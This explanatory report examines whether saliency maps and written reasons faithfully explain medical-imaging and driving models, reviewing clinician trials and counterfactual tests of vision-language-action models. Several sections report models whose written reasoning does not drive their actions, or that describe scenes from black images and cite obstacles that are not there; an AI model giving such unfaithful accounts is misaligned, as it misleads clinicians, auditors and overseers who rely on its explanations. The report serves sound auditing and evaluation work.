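Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally did best, but its average IoU was 24.0 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2 per cent lower. Accurate classification did not guarantee accurate maps. The model recognized tubes, pacemakers and other support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with more than 90 per cent for radiologists.

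Maps were worst for findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this, because it can produce a poor score even when the model recognizes a finding perfectly. On a film 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid is about 143 pixels across. If a square nodule 100 pixels wide lies entirely inside one cell, a map that highlights exactly that cell has an IoU of only 0.49, and a map that highlights a two-by-two block containing it has an IoU of 0.12.

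Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Its hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding. The maps tended to match the reference better when the model was more confident, but the rank correlation across all findings was 0.285, too weak for a doctor to judge a map by the model's confidence.

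The Stanford researchers point out that a poor score does not show whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. A good score is also ambiguous, because an enlarged heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, and a fixed blob over that area would often hit it without using a model.

Treatment can put a spurious cue next to the disease. Zech and colleagues note that many X-rays of pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, show the chest tube used to treat it. A map that highlighted a tube inside the outlined area would count as a hit. A model that relied on the tube could also pass tests at other hospitals, because they use chest tubes too, and still miss pneumothorax in a patient who has not yet received one.

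### Convincing maps of wrong predictions

Comparisons of location usually focus on films where the disease is present. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, also examined what maps look like when the model is wrong. They used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of X-rays on which several radiologists drew boxes around abnormal areas, and kept only the boxes that at least two of three readers agreed on. They computed 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks.

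Even for correct predictions, at most 15.3 per cent of the attribution fell inside the boxes. When a network predicted the wrong disease on an abnormal film, its map still concentrated on the abnormal area more than expected by chance, with a pooled excess of 9.8 per cent. The hospital reviewer could therefore see a real abnormality marked under the wrong diagnosis, and the accurate location would make the error harder to notice.

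Missed findings showed a similar pattern. In 51.4 per cent of one vision transformer's misses, including every enlarged heart it missed, the map highlighted the relevant area even though the network did not report the finding. Zain and colleagues call these misses "attentive". Because the heart is always near the middle of the film, highlighting there is weak evidence that a network has assessed the heart's size.

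The audit was limited by its single dataset and coarse boxes. It also explained only the highest-scoring class, which excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. Zain and colleagues present the audit as a way to find warning signs before deployment, alongside ordinary error analysis.

They also ran the weight randomization test. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization was −0.164 for the vision transformer and 0.263 for a newer convolutional network, but 0.512 for DenseNet-121, which they count as a marginal failure. DeGrave and colleagues had used the same DenseNet-121 design with a method closely related to integrated gradients. Their maps may therefore have depended less on the trained weights than they assumed. The marker swaps do not have this weakness, because they measured the model's output directly.

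## What clinicians do when they are shown an explanation

A vendor could admit that its pneumonia detector sometimes relies on the wrong cue but argue that the explanation map makes it safe, because a doctor who sees the wrong area highlighted will ignore the output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this argument in a randomized study, using biased models whose maps showed the bias.

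### A model that treated old age as pneumonia

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged the first two cases without AI, as a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

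One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia score. Its maps highlighted bone outside the lungs because low bone density is a sign of age.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

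| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A loss of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong judgement in nine. The maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Because the interval includes zero, the trial doesn't show that the maps helped. It doesn't show that they were useless either, since a benefit of 5 or even 7 points would fit the data, as would a small harm. The width of the interval implies a standard error of

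$$\frac{7.2 - (-2.7)}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

With that precision, a trial has about a four in five chance of detecting a true benefit of 7 points, but it will usually miss a benefit of 3.

The maps are unlikely to make up for all of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost, because even the upper end of the interval, 7.2 points, is less than two-thirds of that loss. Clinicians shown the maps still did worse than they had with no AI, by somewhere between 4.9 and 13.2 points, which is the most important figure for the vendor's argument.

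The trial also provides only weak evidence that maps make a good model more useful. The gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points have widely overlapping intervals, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of these clinicians were not specialists in reading X-rays, and a radiologist might object sooner to a heat map that highlights the collarbones. But this fault was unusually easy to see, and a cue that overlaps the lungs would be harder to notice. The result is consistent with the dog-breed experiment, in which heat maps didn't lead people to reject a model that relied on a spurious cue.

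### Right advice and wrong advice

A reader's overall accuracy $A$ combines two quantities that can move in opposite directions. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, then

$$A = p\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the reader's accuracy when the model is right and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the accuracy when it is wrong. A safeguard has to work in the second group, which is usually the smaller one.

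In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024) gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each. The physicians read each X-ray unaided and then received a diagnosis from a simulated AI assistant, which was right three-quarters of the time. Some diagnoses came with a local explanation (a box around the abnormal area) and others with a global explanation (a set of similar images from earlier patients).

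*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a summary by RSNA, which published the study, reports that when the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time with boxes and 85.3 per cent with similar images. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6 per cent of the time with boxes and 26.1 per cent with similar images, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighting these figures by the share of correct advice gives an overall accuracy of 75.5 per cent with boxes and 70.5 per cent with similar images. A hospital that looked only at those totals would choose the boxes and wouldn't notice that its physicians were wrong in about three in four cases where the advice was wrong. The study didn't compare either kind of explanation with plain advice, so its results can't show how much of that failure the explanations caused.

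In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctor chose a grade, then could revise it after seeing the model's prediction alone, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The researchers had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best in their tests of faithfulness.

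Average accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 with the prediction (p = 0.002). With the map it reached 88.5, which was not a significant further gain (p = 0.35). The published counts of decisions make it possible to separate the cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong:

| Correct decisions | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
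| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 (86.0%) | 612 (91.3%) | 616 (91.9%) |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56.2%) | 42 (47.2%) | 43 (48.3%) |

After seeing wrong predictions, the doctors changed eight correct grades to incorrect ones. When they then saw the maps for those predictions, they corrected three errors and made two new ones. Seeing the model's predictions improved their grading on average but made it worse when the model was wrong. The maps changed little in either case.

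The model was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so the bottom row gives little information about other kinds of error. Jin and colleagues also point out that the doctors had already committed to a grade before they saw the map, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Showing the map together with the prediction might have had a larger effect, in either direction.

Interviews suggested another reason, which was that the doctors couldn't tell what the highlighted areas meant. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a highlighted patch meant dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, but rejected the idea because the map had left out a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere. Others wanted to know why areas outside the tumour were highlighted.

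### Adding reasons in words

Written explanations, in which a model gives reasons for its output, could supply what the neurosurgeons found missing. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations in *Fool Me Once?*. They generated them with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and responds in words, after training it on explanations taken from radiology reports.

The readers were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. The experimenters set the AI's accuracy at 70 per cent.

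Average accuracy across all films did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, readers who had only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Readers with only the text accepted the AI's finding 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. More agreement helps when the AI is right, and text did give better results than maps when the finding was correct but the explanation was poor. But the text led to over-reliance, because it made readers more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

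Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct. This differs from faithfulness, because a sentence can accurately describe a shadow on the film that the model never used. Clinically sound text was especially harmful when the AI's finding was wrong, making readers 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Readers also did 4.9 points worse with maps than with no explanation when a good map accompanied a wrong finding or a poor map accompanied a correct one.

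When the explanation's quality matched the AI's correctness, a map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with the AI's finding alone. But a hospital can't ensure this match without already knowing which outputs are wrong. The chest X-ray audit by Zain and colleagues found many harmful mismatches, in which the map marked a real abnormality under the wrong diagnosis.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports a more favourable result for written reasons. In the study, 101 US radiologists typed a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), a ranked list of five diagnoses with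 short justifications (30), or a step-by-step account of the reasoning (23). The step-by-step group scored 12.2 points higher than the control group (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the single-diagnosis group (0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. Each format came from a different prompt, and the step-by-step prompt also produced more correct diagnoses, at 80 per cent compared with 75 for the plain diagnosis and 65 for the top item on the list. Physicians' advantage with the step-by-step format remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, although this also removed the cases where the choice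 of format could matter most.

Radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time when these came with incorrect step-by-step reasoning, 30.6 per cent when they came with no explanation, and 80.0 per cent when they came in the ranked list. This is the most direct evidence on catching errors, and it suggests that radiologists caught no more of them with the reasoning than with the diagnosis alone. The comparison is rough because the model was wrong on only four, five and seven cases in the three formats, and these weren't all the same cases.

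### Why trust is a poor substitute

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Clinicians' trust in the system rose in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

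Even the review's count of accuracy gains should be read with care. It lists 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on decisions. One of its examples is the neurosurgeons' rise in accuracy from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but nearly all of that gain came when they saw the prediction, before they had seen a map.

More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model deserves it, and in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether it did. On average they ranked the version with written explanations first, although it led them to accept the most wrong findings. They ranked the version with maps last and judged it to be 17 per cent less accurate, although all four versions had the same accuracy.

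Prinster and colleagues measured "simple trust", roughly how quickly a physician accepts or rejects the AI's advice. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident physicians felt or how useful they found the AI, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the change in behaviour.

Trust can also depend on how plausible an explanation seems. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted a diagnosis slightly more when the AI's reasons overlapped with their own (correlation 0.087). Even this weak tendency is a concern for auditors, because an explanation can match a clinician's reasoning without reflecting how the AI reached its diagnosis.

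### Who benefits, and on which tasks

Explanations can still help people use good advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with correct advice, and some of the X-rays had marks showing where the problem was. The marks helped doctors who weren't experts in the task. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain, again using only cases where the advice was correct. Both results are relevant to a clinic without a radiologist, but neither can show whether the same doctors would notice a mistake in the advice.

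Physicians' expertise affects when an explanation helps them. Among those who received correct advice in the study by Prinster and colleagues, non-experts did better with boxes than with similar images when the AI's reported confidence was high, while experts did so when it was low. One possible reason is that experts need no help finding an obvious pneumonia but can use help with a subtle one.

Explanations seem more useful for catching errors when they contain a claim the reader can check on the image. A reader can see whether a box labelled "nodule" contains a nodule, but can't check in the same way whether a red patch marks an area that influenced the score. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and find local errors, but not judge the logic the system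 used to assign a stage.

Other formats make clinicians compare alternatives. Ud Din and colleagues describe two promising but very small experiments by Cabitza and colleagues. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer to the level the system warranted. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent.

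Larger tests of ordinary heat maps were less encouraging. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, though the researchers had drawn these explanations by hand. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

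### Measuring the reader before relying on one

A hospital that wants to count its radiologists as a safeguard needs two rates. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $c$ the share of its wrong outputs that the reader corrects, and $d$ the share of its correct outputs that the reader replaces with a wrong answer. The error rate of the reader and model together is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,d$$

Doctors who review a model's predictions reduce errors only if they correct more wrong predictions than they wrongly overrule correct ones. In the neurosurgeon experiment, doctors who saw both the prediction and the explanation map corrected 43 of the model's 89 errors but wrongly overruled 54 of its 670 correct predictions. The model alone was wrong 11.7 per cent of the time, and the doctors using it were wrong 13.2 per cent of the time. That difference is small, and three difficult scans could account for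 much of it, but the doctors' review did not make the final answers more accurate than the model's. A hospital might still accept extra mistakes of one kind to avoid more dangerous ones, so it should count missed disease and false alarms separately.

The hospital reviewer could run such a test before approving the pneumonia detector. The hospital's own radiologists would read films without AI, with the score alone, and with both the score and the map. The reviewer needs the readings without AI to tell whether a wrong score made the radiologists worse than they would have been on their own, and the readings with the score alone to separate the map's effect from the score's. Each condition should use different radiologists, or different but comparable films, so that nobody reads the same film more than once.

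The test needs roughly 100 different wrong outputs to estimate $c$ to within about 10 points, and a random sample from an accurate model would contain very few. The reviewer can add films that the detector is known to misread, along with outputs from a deliberately biased copy, as Jabbour and colleagues did. Some of the planted faults should lie over the lungs, where the map will look normal. A test with many errors may make radiologists more suspicious than on an ordinary shift, so the measured $c$ is probably optimistic.

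The screen layout and the order of steps should match the planned use, because a radiologist who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the score may treat the score differently from one who sees it alongside the film. The time available also matters. Readers in the study by Kayser and colleagues took 36.0 seconds per film with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with a map and text, and a busy department may not have the extra seven seconds.

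The reviewer should then break down $c$ by error type and patient group. A model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia raises most of its false alarms in the oldest patients, and radiologists who catch most errors overall might still miss those. If they do, requiring human oversight won't be enough, and the hospital needs another control, such as withholding the score for patients over 80 until the vendor fixes the model.

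## Driving systems: heat maps and written reasons

A driving system's camera that records 20 frames per second produces 72,000 images an hour, and each can have its own steering command and heat map. An auditor can't study every image for half a minute or more, as a doctor can with a single X-ray. The auditor will see a small selection after the drive and must judge from it whether the system steers and brakes for good reasons.

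A pneumonia detector chooses between classes, whereas a driving model outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, or a path, which lists the car's positions over the next few seconds. Each command changes what the camera records next, so the video contains traces of the car's recent actions. A model can use these traces as a spurious cue that no single X-ray contains.

### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

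*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a simple example. In imitation learning, a network learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from recorded images. Suppose the images include the dashboard, where an indicator comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the indicator, but on the road it fails to brake, because the indicator stays off until the car is already braking. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the network has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

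This thought experiment shows a limit of even a faithful map. A map of the first network's braking decisions would highlight the brake indicator light, and an auditor might accept that because the light is clearly related to braking. But the map only marks a location, so it can't show that the light is an effect of braking rather than a cause.

With video, a network can rely on the wrong cue even when its heat map highlights a sensible part of the image. When a driver brakes behind another car, the gap closes more slowly from one frame to the next. A network that receives several frames could learn to infer from this change that the driver is already braking, and output "keep braking". Its map would highlight the car ahead, just like the map of a network that brakes because that car is too close.

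Accuracy on recorded drives won't expose a model that just repeats its previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. If a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, the action changes only twice in that minute's 1,200 frames, so a rule that copies the previous action is right 99.8 per cent of the time. But if the same rule controls a car that isn't braking, it will never start to brake.

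De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in video games and simple control tasks. In Pong, for example, they printed the previous action as a small number on the screen. Networks trained on screens with the number were better at predicting the expert's moves than networks trained without it, but they played worse.

Wang and colleagues tested driving networks in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions was better at predicting held-out demonstration drives than one that did not. When the two networks drove, the one with the history covered 54 per cent of the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, and Wang and colleagues did not test why the history made the driving worse. The likely explanation is that the network copied the car's past motion, but an auditor would want to change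 the history and see how the output responds before accepting that.

### Moving the objects that PilotNet's map highlighted

An early attempt to check a driving map against behaviour came from NVIDIA. Its PilotNet is a convolutional network that takes an image from a front camera and outputs a steering command, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, drew its maps from the activations of its five convolutional layers. They averaged the feature maps in each layer to get $\bar A_l$, then worked down from the top layer to the image:

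$$M_5 = \bar A_5, \qquad M_l = \bar A_l \odot U(M_{l+1})$$

Here $U$ enlarges a map to the size of the one below it, and $\odot$ multiplies the two cell by cell. A region stays bright only if it is active at every level. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars or grass along its edge. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal crosswalk line.

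The highlighted objects are ones a human driver would use, but the map is calculated without the steering command. Three further layers turn the convolutional features into that command, and the map doesn't use them. Replacing the weights of those layers with random numbers would make the steering meaningless but leave the map unchanged. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the highlighted objects control the steering.

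Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the pixels highlighted in the heat map affected steering. They selected the pixels above a brightness threshold and expanded the selection by 30 pixels. Then they shifted the selection, the remaining background, or the whole image sideways, and measured the median change in steering across 200 images. Shifting the selection changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

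This is good evidence that the highlighted areas, taken together, mattered for steering, but weaker evidence that the map is a good guide to any one decision. The 30-pixel margin includes a lot of the surrounding scene, and the researchers did not shift other regions of the same size for comparison. The map could also miss the decisive object in a quarter of the images, and the median might barely change. Because PilotNet only steers, the test can't show whether a system would stop for a pedestrian highlighted on its map.

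### Covering the regions that a network attends to

Other driving networks have a heat map built in. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a network that divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and gives each cell an attention weight. The weights add up to one, and the network multiplies each cell's features by that cell's weight before computing the steering. Attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On about seven hours of highway and city driving from the company Comma.ai, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

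Because the weights are part of the model's own calculation, it is tempting to treat them as its reasons. Kim and Canny warn against this. An attention network has to pass on anything that might matter, such as the trees and bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers may then ignore it. So they tested each highlighted region:

1. Sample 500 points from the attention map, with more points where the weights are high.
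2. Group nearby points into clusters, and draw an outline around each cluster.
3. Set the pixels inside one outline to zero, run the network again and measure how much worse its steering prediction gets.
4. Remove the region from the map if covering it has no effect.

In the Comma.ai recordings, 62 per cent of the regions had no effect on the steering. In about an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre, the figure was 58 per cent. Most of the regions shown to an auditor in the unfiltered maps would therefore have been irrelevant.

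The true share could be lower, because covering one region at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other, such as the left and right lane markings. A filter that keeps only regions whose removal hurts accuracy would also discard what an auditor most needs to see, such as a shadow that pulls the car off course, because covering the shadow would improve the prediction. Measuring the change in steering in either direction avoids this.

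### Randomization tests on object detectors

Some driving systems compute steering directly from pixels, but many first use an object detector, which draws labeled boxes around cars and pedestrians. For each object, the detector outputs a class and the position of each edge of the box, and each of these outputs has its own attribution map.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* applied the weight randomization test to three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. The researchers scored the maps by eye, giving higher scores to maps that changed more when the weights were randomized. The scores depended more on the detector than on the attribution method. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5, while the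 two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 because their maps had a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomization.

Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because the software was computing a plain gradient. The method differs from a plain gradient only in how it handles ReLUs, and this detector has none. A vendor could truthfully state that "guided backpropagation passed", but this result would not show how the method behaves on another detector.

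The study is weak evidence about driving systems. Its weight test used 15 everyday photographs, and its label test used one type of detector on images of marine debris. Its criteria for passing are also inconsistent. In the discussion of the weight test, every method passes because all the maps changed, but in the conclusion only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. An auditor should run the test on the detector in the car, separately for the class and for the box, with a threshold fixed beforehand.

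### Answers about a black image

Newer driving models can describe the scene and give reasons in words, which are easier to interpret than a red patch on a heat map. Anyone can check a reason such as "Slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" against the video, but the text the model produces may not depend on the video.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about 19,200 images. They gave 12 vision-language models normal images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and completely black images. The questions covered what nearby objects were doing, what they would do next, and what the car should do.

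GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 75.75 out of 100 for its planning answers with normal images and 73.21 with black ones. Another language model graded these answers, partly on how coherent the explanation was, so fluent general advice such as keeping a safe distance could earn a high score. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for questions about how an object was moving, which had three possible answers:

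| Model | Normal image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |

Three models lost at least 20 points without an image, so their answers did depend on it. The other four models' scores hardly changed. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, and Xie and colleagues think the models beat that by using the wording of the questions, which named the camera and the object's position in the picture. The common answer "going ahead" is also a good guess on most roads. Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from data in which 78.6 per cent of answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", so they had to rebalance the set.

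When the images were damaged, people's accuracy fell sharply but most models' accuracy barely changed, which could be mistaken for robustness. When the question mentioned the damage, several models became less accurate, partly because they began answering that they could not tell. An auditor can easily repeat the black-image test, and should count any detailed description of the road as a failure.

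These models are old, and they were answering questions, not driving. The results show that a model can describe a scene convincingly from text alone, but they do not show what happens in a model that also plans the car's path.

### Whether the written reasons affect the path

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces both text and a planned path, usually with the text first. That order suggests that the path follows from the reasons in the text. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained such models on about 50,000 samples of real driving, leaving out different parts of the input or output. The scores below are for three-second plans, and higher is better. The open-loop score measures how closely the plan matches the recorded drive, and the closed-loop score measures how well the car drives when it follows the plan in a simulation where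 other traffic doesn't react.

| Version of the model | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, and data on speed, past positions and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same, without written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Same, without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, without the data on speed, past positions and route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model without images planned as well as the others by extending the car's recent motion. This is the copycat problem again, with the past action now supplied as text. In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions and left the images unchanged. In every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still gave the correct direction, such as a left turn, while the planned path went the opposite way.

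Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training, but the benchmark may explain part of the result. A model with no images can score 92.92, so the score can't show whether a planner uses the road scene. They also replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score hardly changed (92.39). But two different paths can get the same score, so it would have been better to measure how far the path moved.

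Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did measure it, in four publicly released models. They edited the model's own reasoning, kept the images fixed and let the model plan again. Since any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}},\, a_{\text{self}})$$

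Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned with the original text, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after a paraphrase, and $D$ the average distance between matching points on two paths. If reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. For scale, the test was also run with the cameras blanked. The table gives the results in metres. The last column counts how often the path planned with the model's original text ended on the side, left or right, that the text stated.

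| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision changed | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. On that set, AutoVLA's path matched its stated side in 187 of 202 cases.

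AutoVLA usually went the way its text stated, but changing the decision in the text affected its path less than a row of meaningless dots did. The text and the path probably agree because both reflect the same scene. By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's path responded to the meaning of its text, but the side named in the text matched the side it took in only 46 per cent of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

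Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak because even the largest effect of a change in meaning was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding standard, since a smaller effect could still matter a great deal in traffic. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, so a false reason can divert the car. Deleting the text gives stronger evidence of weak coupling. It moved this model's path no more than rewording did, which suggests that the model doesn't need its stated reason to plan its usual path.

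The left–right comparison may also underrate the Alpamayo models. Their text often describes a small "nudge" around an obstacle. If the road bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it was pointing. AutoVLA's statements may more often describe full turns, which are easier to match.

The same team also erased from the video the object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging after the black-image results. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

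### Matching reasons that have no effect, and false reasons that do

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Uber, reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with text about a pedestrian or a car while it drove along an empty simulated road. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated vehicle had travelled 14.9 metres less than normal with the pedestrian text and 20.1 metres less with the car text. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text, and its predicted path didn't change at all. Text telling the model to accelerate increased the distance it planned to cover but had no clear effect on the distance it drove.

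This fits the results of Manalu and colleagues better than the two teams' conclusions suggest. Both teams found that the meaning of the text can change Alpamayo-1.5's path. The Uber team looked at speed on an empty road, where nothing in the images contradicted a claim about an obstacle. They also used a simulator unlike the model's training data, and they call their effect sizes upper bounds.

Nguyen and colleagues found that inserting text into ORION's reasoning shortened the distance it planned to drive, regardless of what the text meant. They took one piece of reasoning that had led the model to brake and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.846 metres. Yet ORION had the best agreement between words and actions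 of the three models they tested, so an auditor who checked only that agreement would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

A written reason can affect the car's path and still be false. On an empty suburban road in the simulator, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The original text apparently gave the actual reason the car had stopped, which is useful to an engineer, but stopping for obstacles that don't exist is also a reason not to let the car drive.

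In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the error in the planned path ($r = -0.1$). With only 13 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The researchers also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and saw no change in its path, but they did this in only one scene, which can't outweigh the larger experiments.

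### Developers' figures and cars on the road

Developers have started to measure consistency themselves. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the earlier Alpamayo model, credits one contributor with building an automatic evaluator for the reasoning text. According to Nguyen and colleagues, NVIDIA reports how well reasons and actions agree but doesn't publish its method, and it trained version 1.5 further to improve this agreement. Independent results on that training are mixed. The Uber team found that inserted text had three to five times as much effect on version 1.5 as on the earlier model, but in the left–right comparison the newer model did no better.

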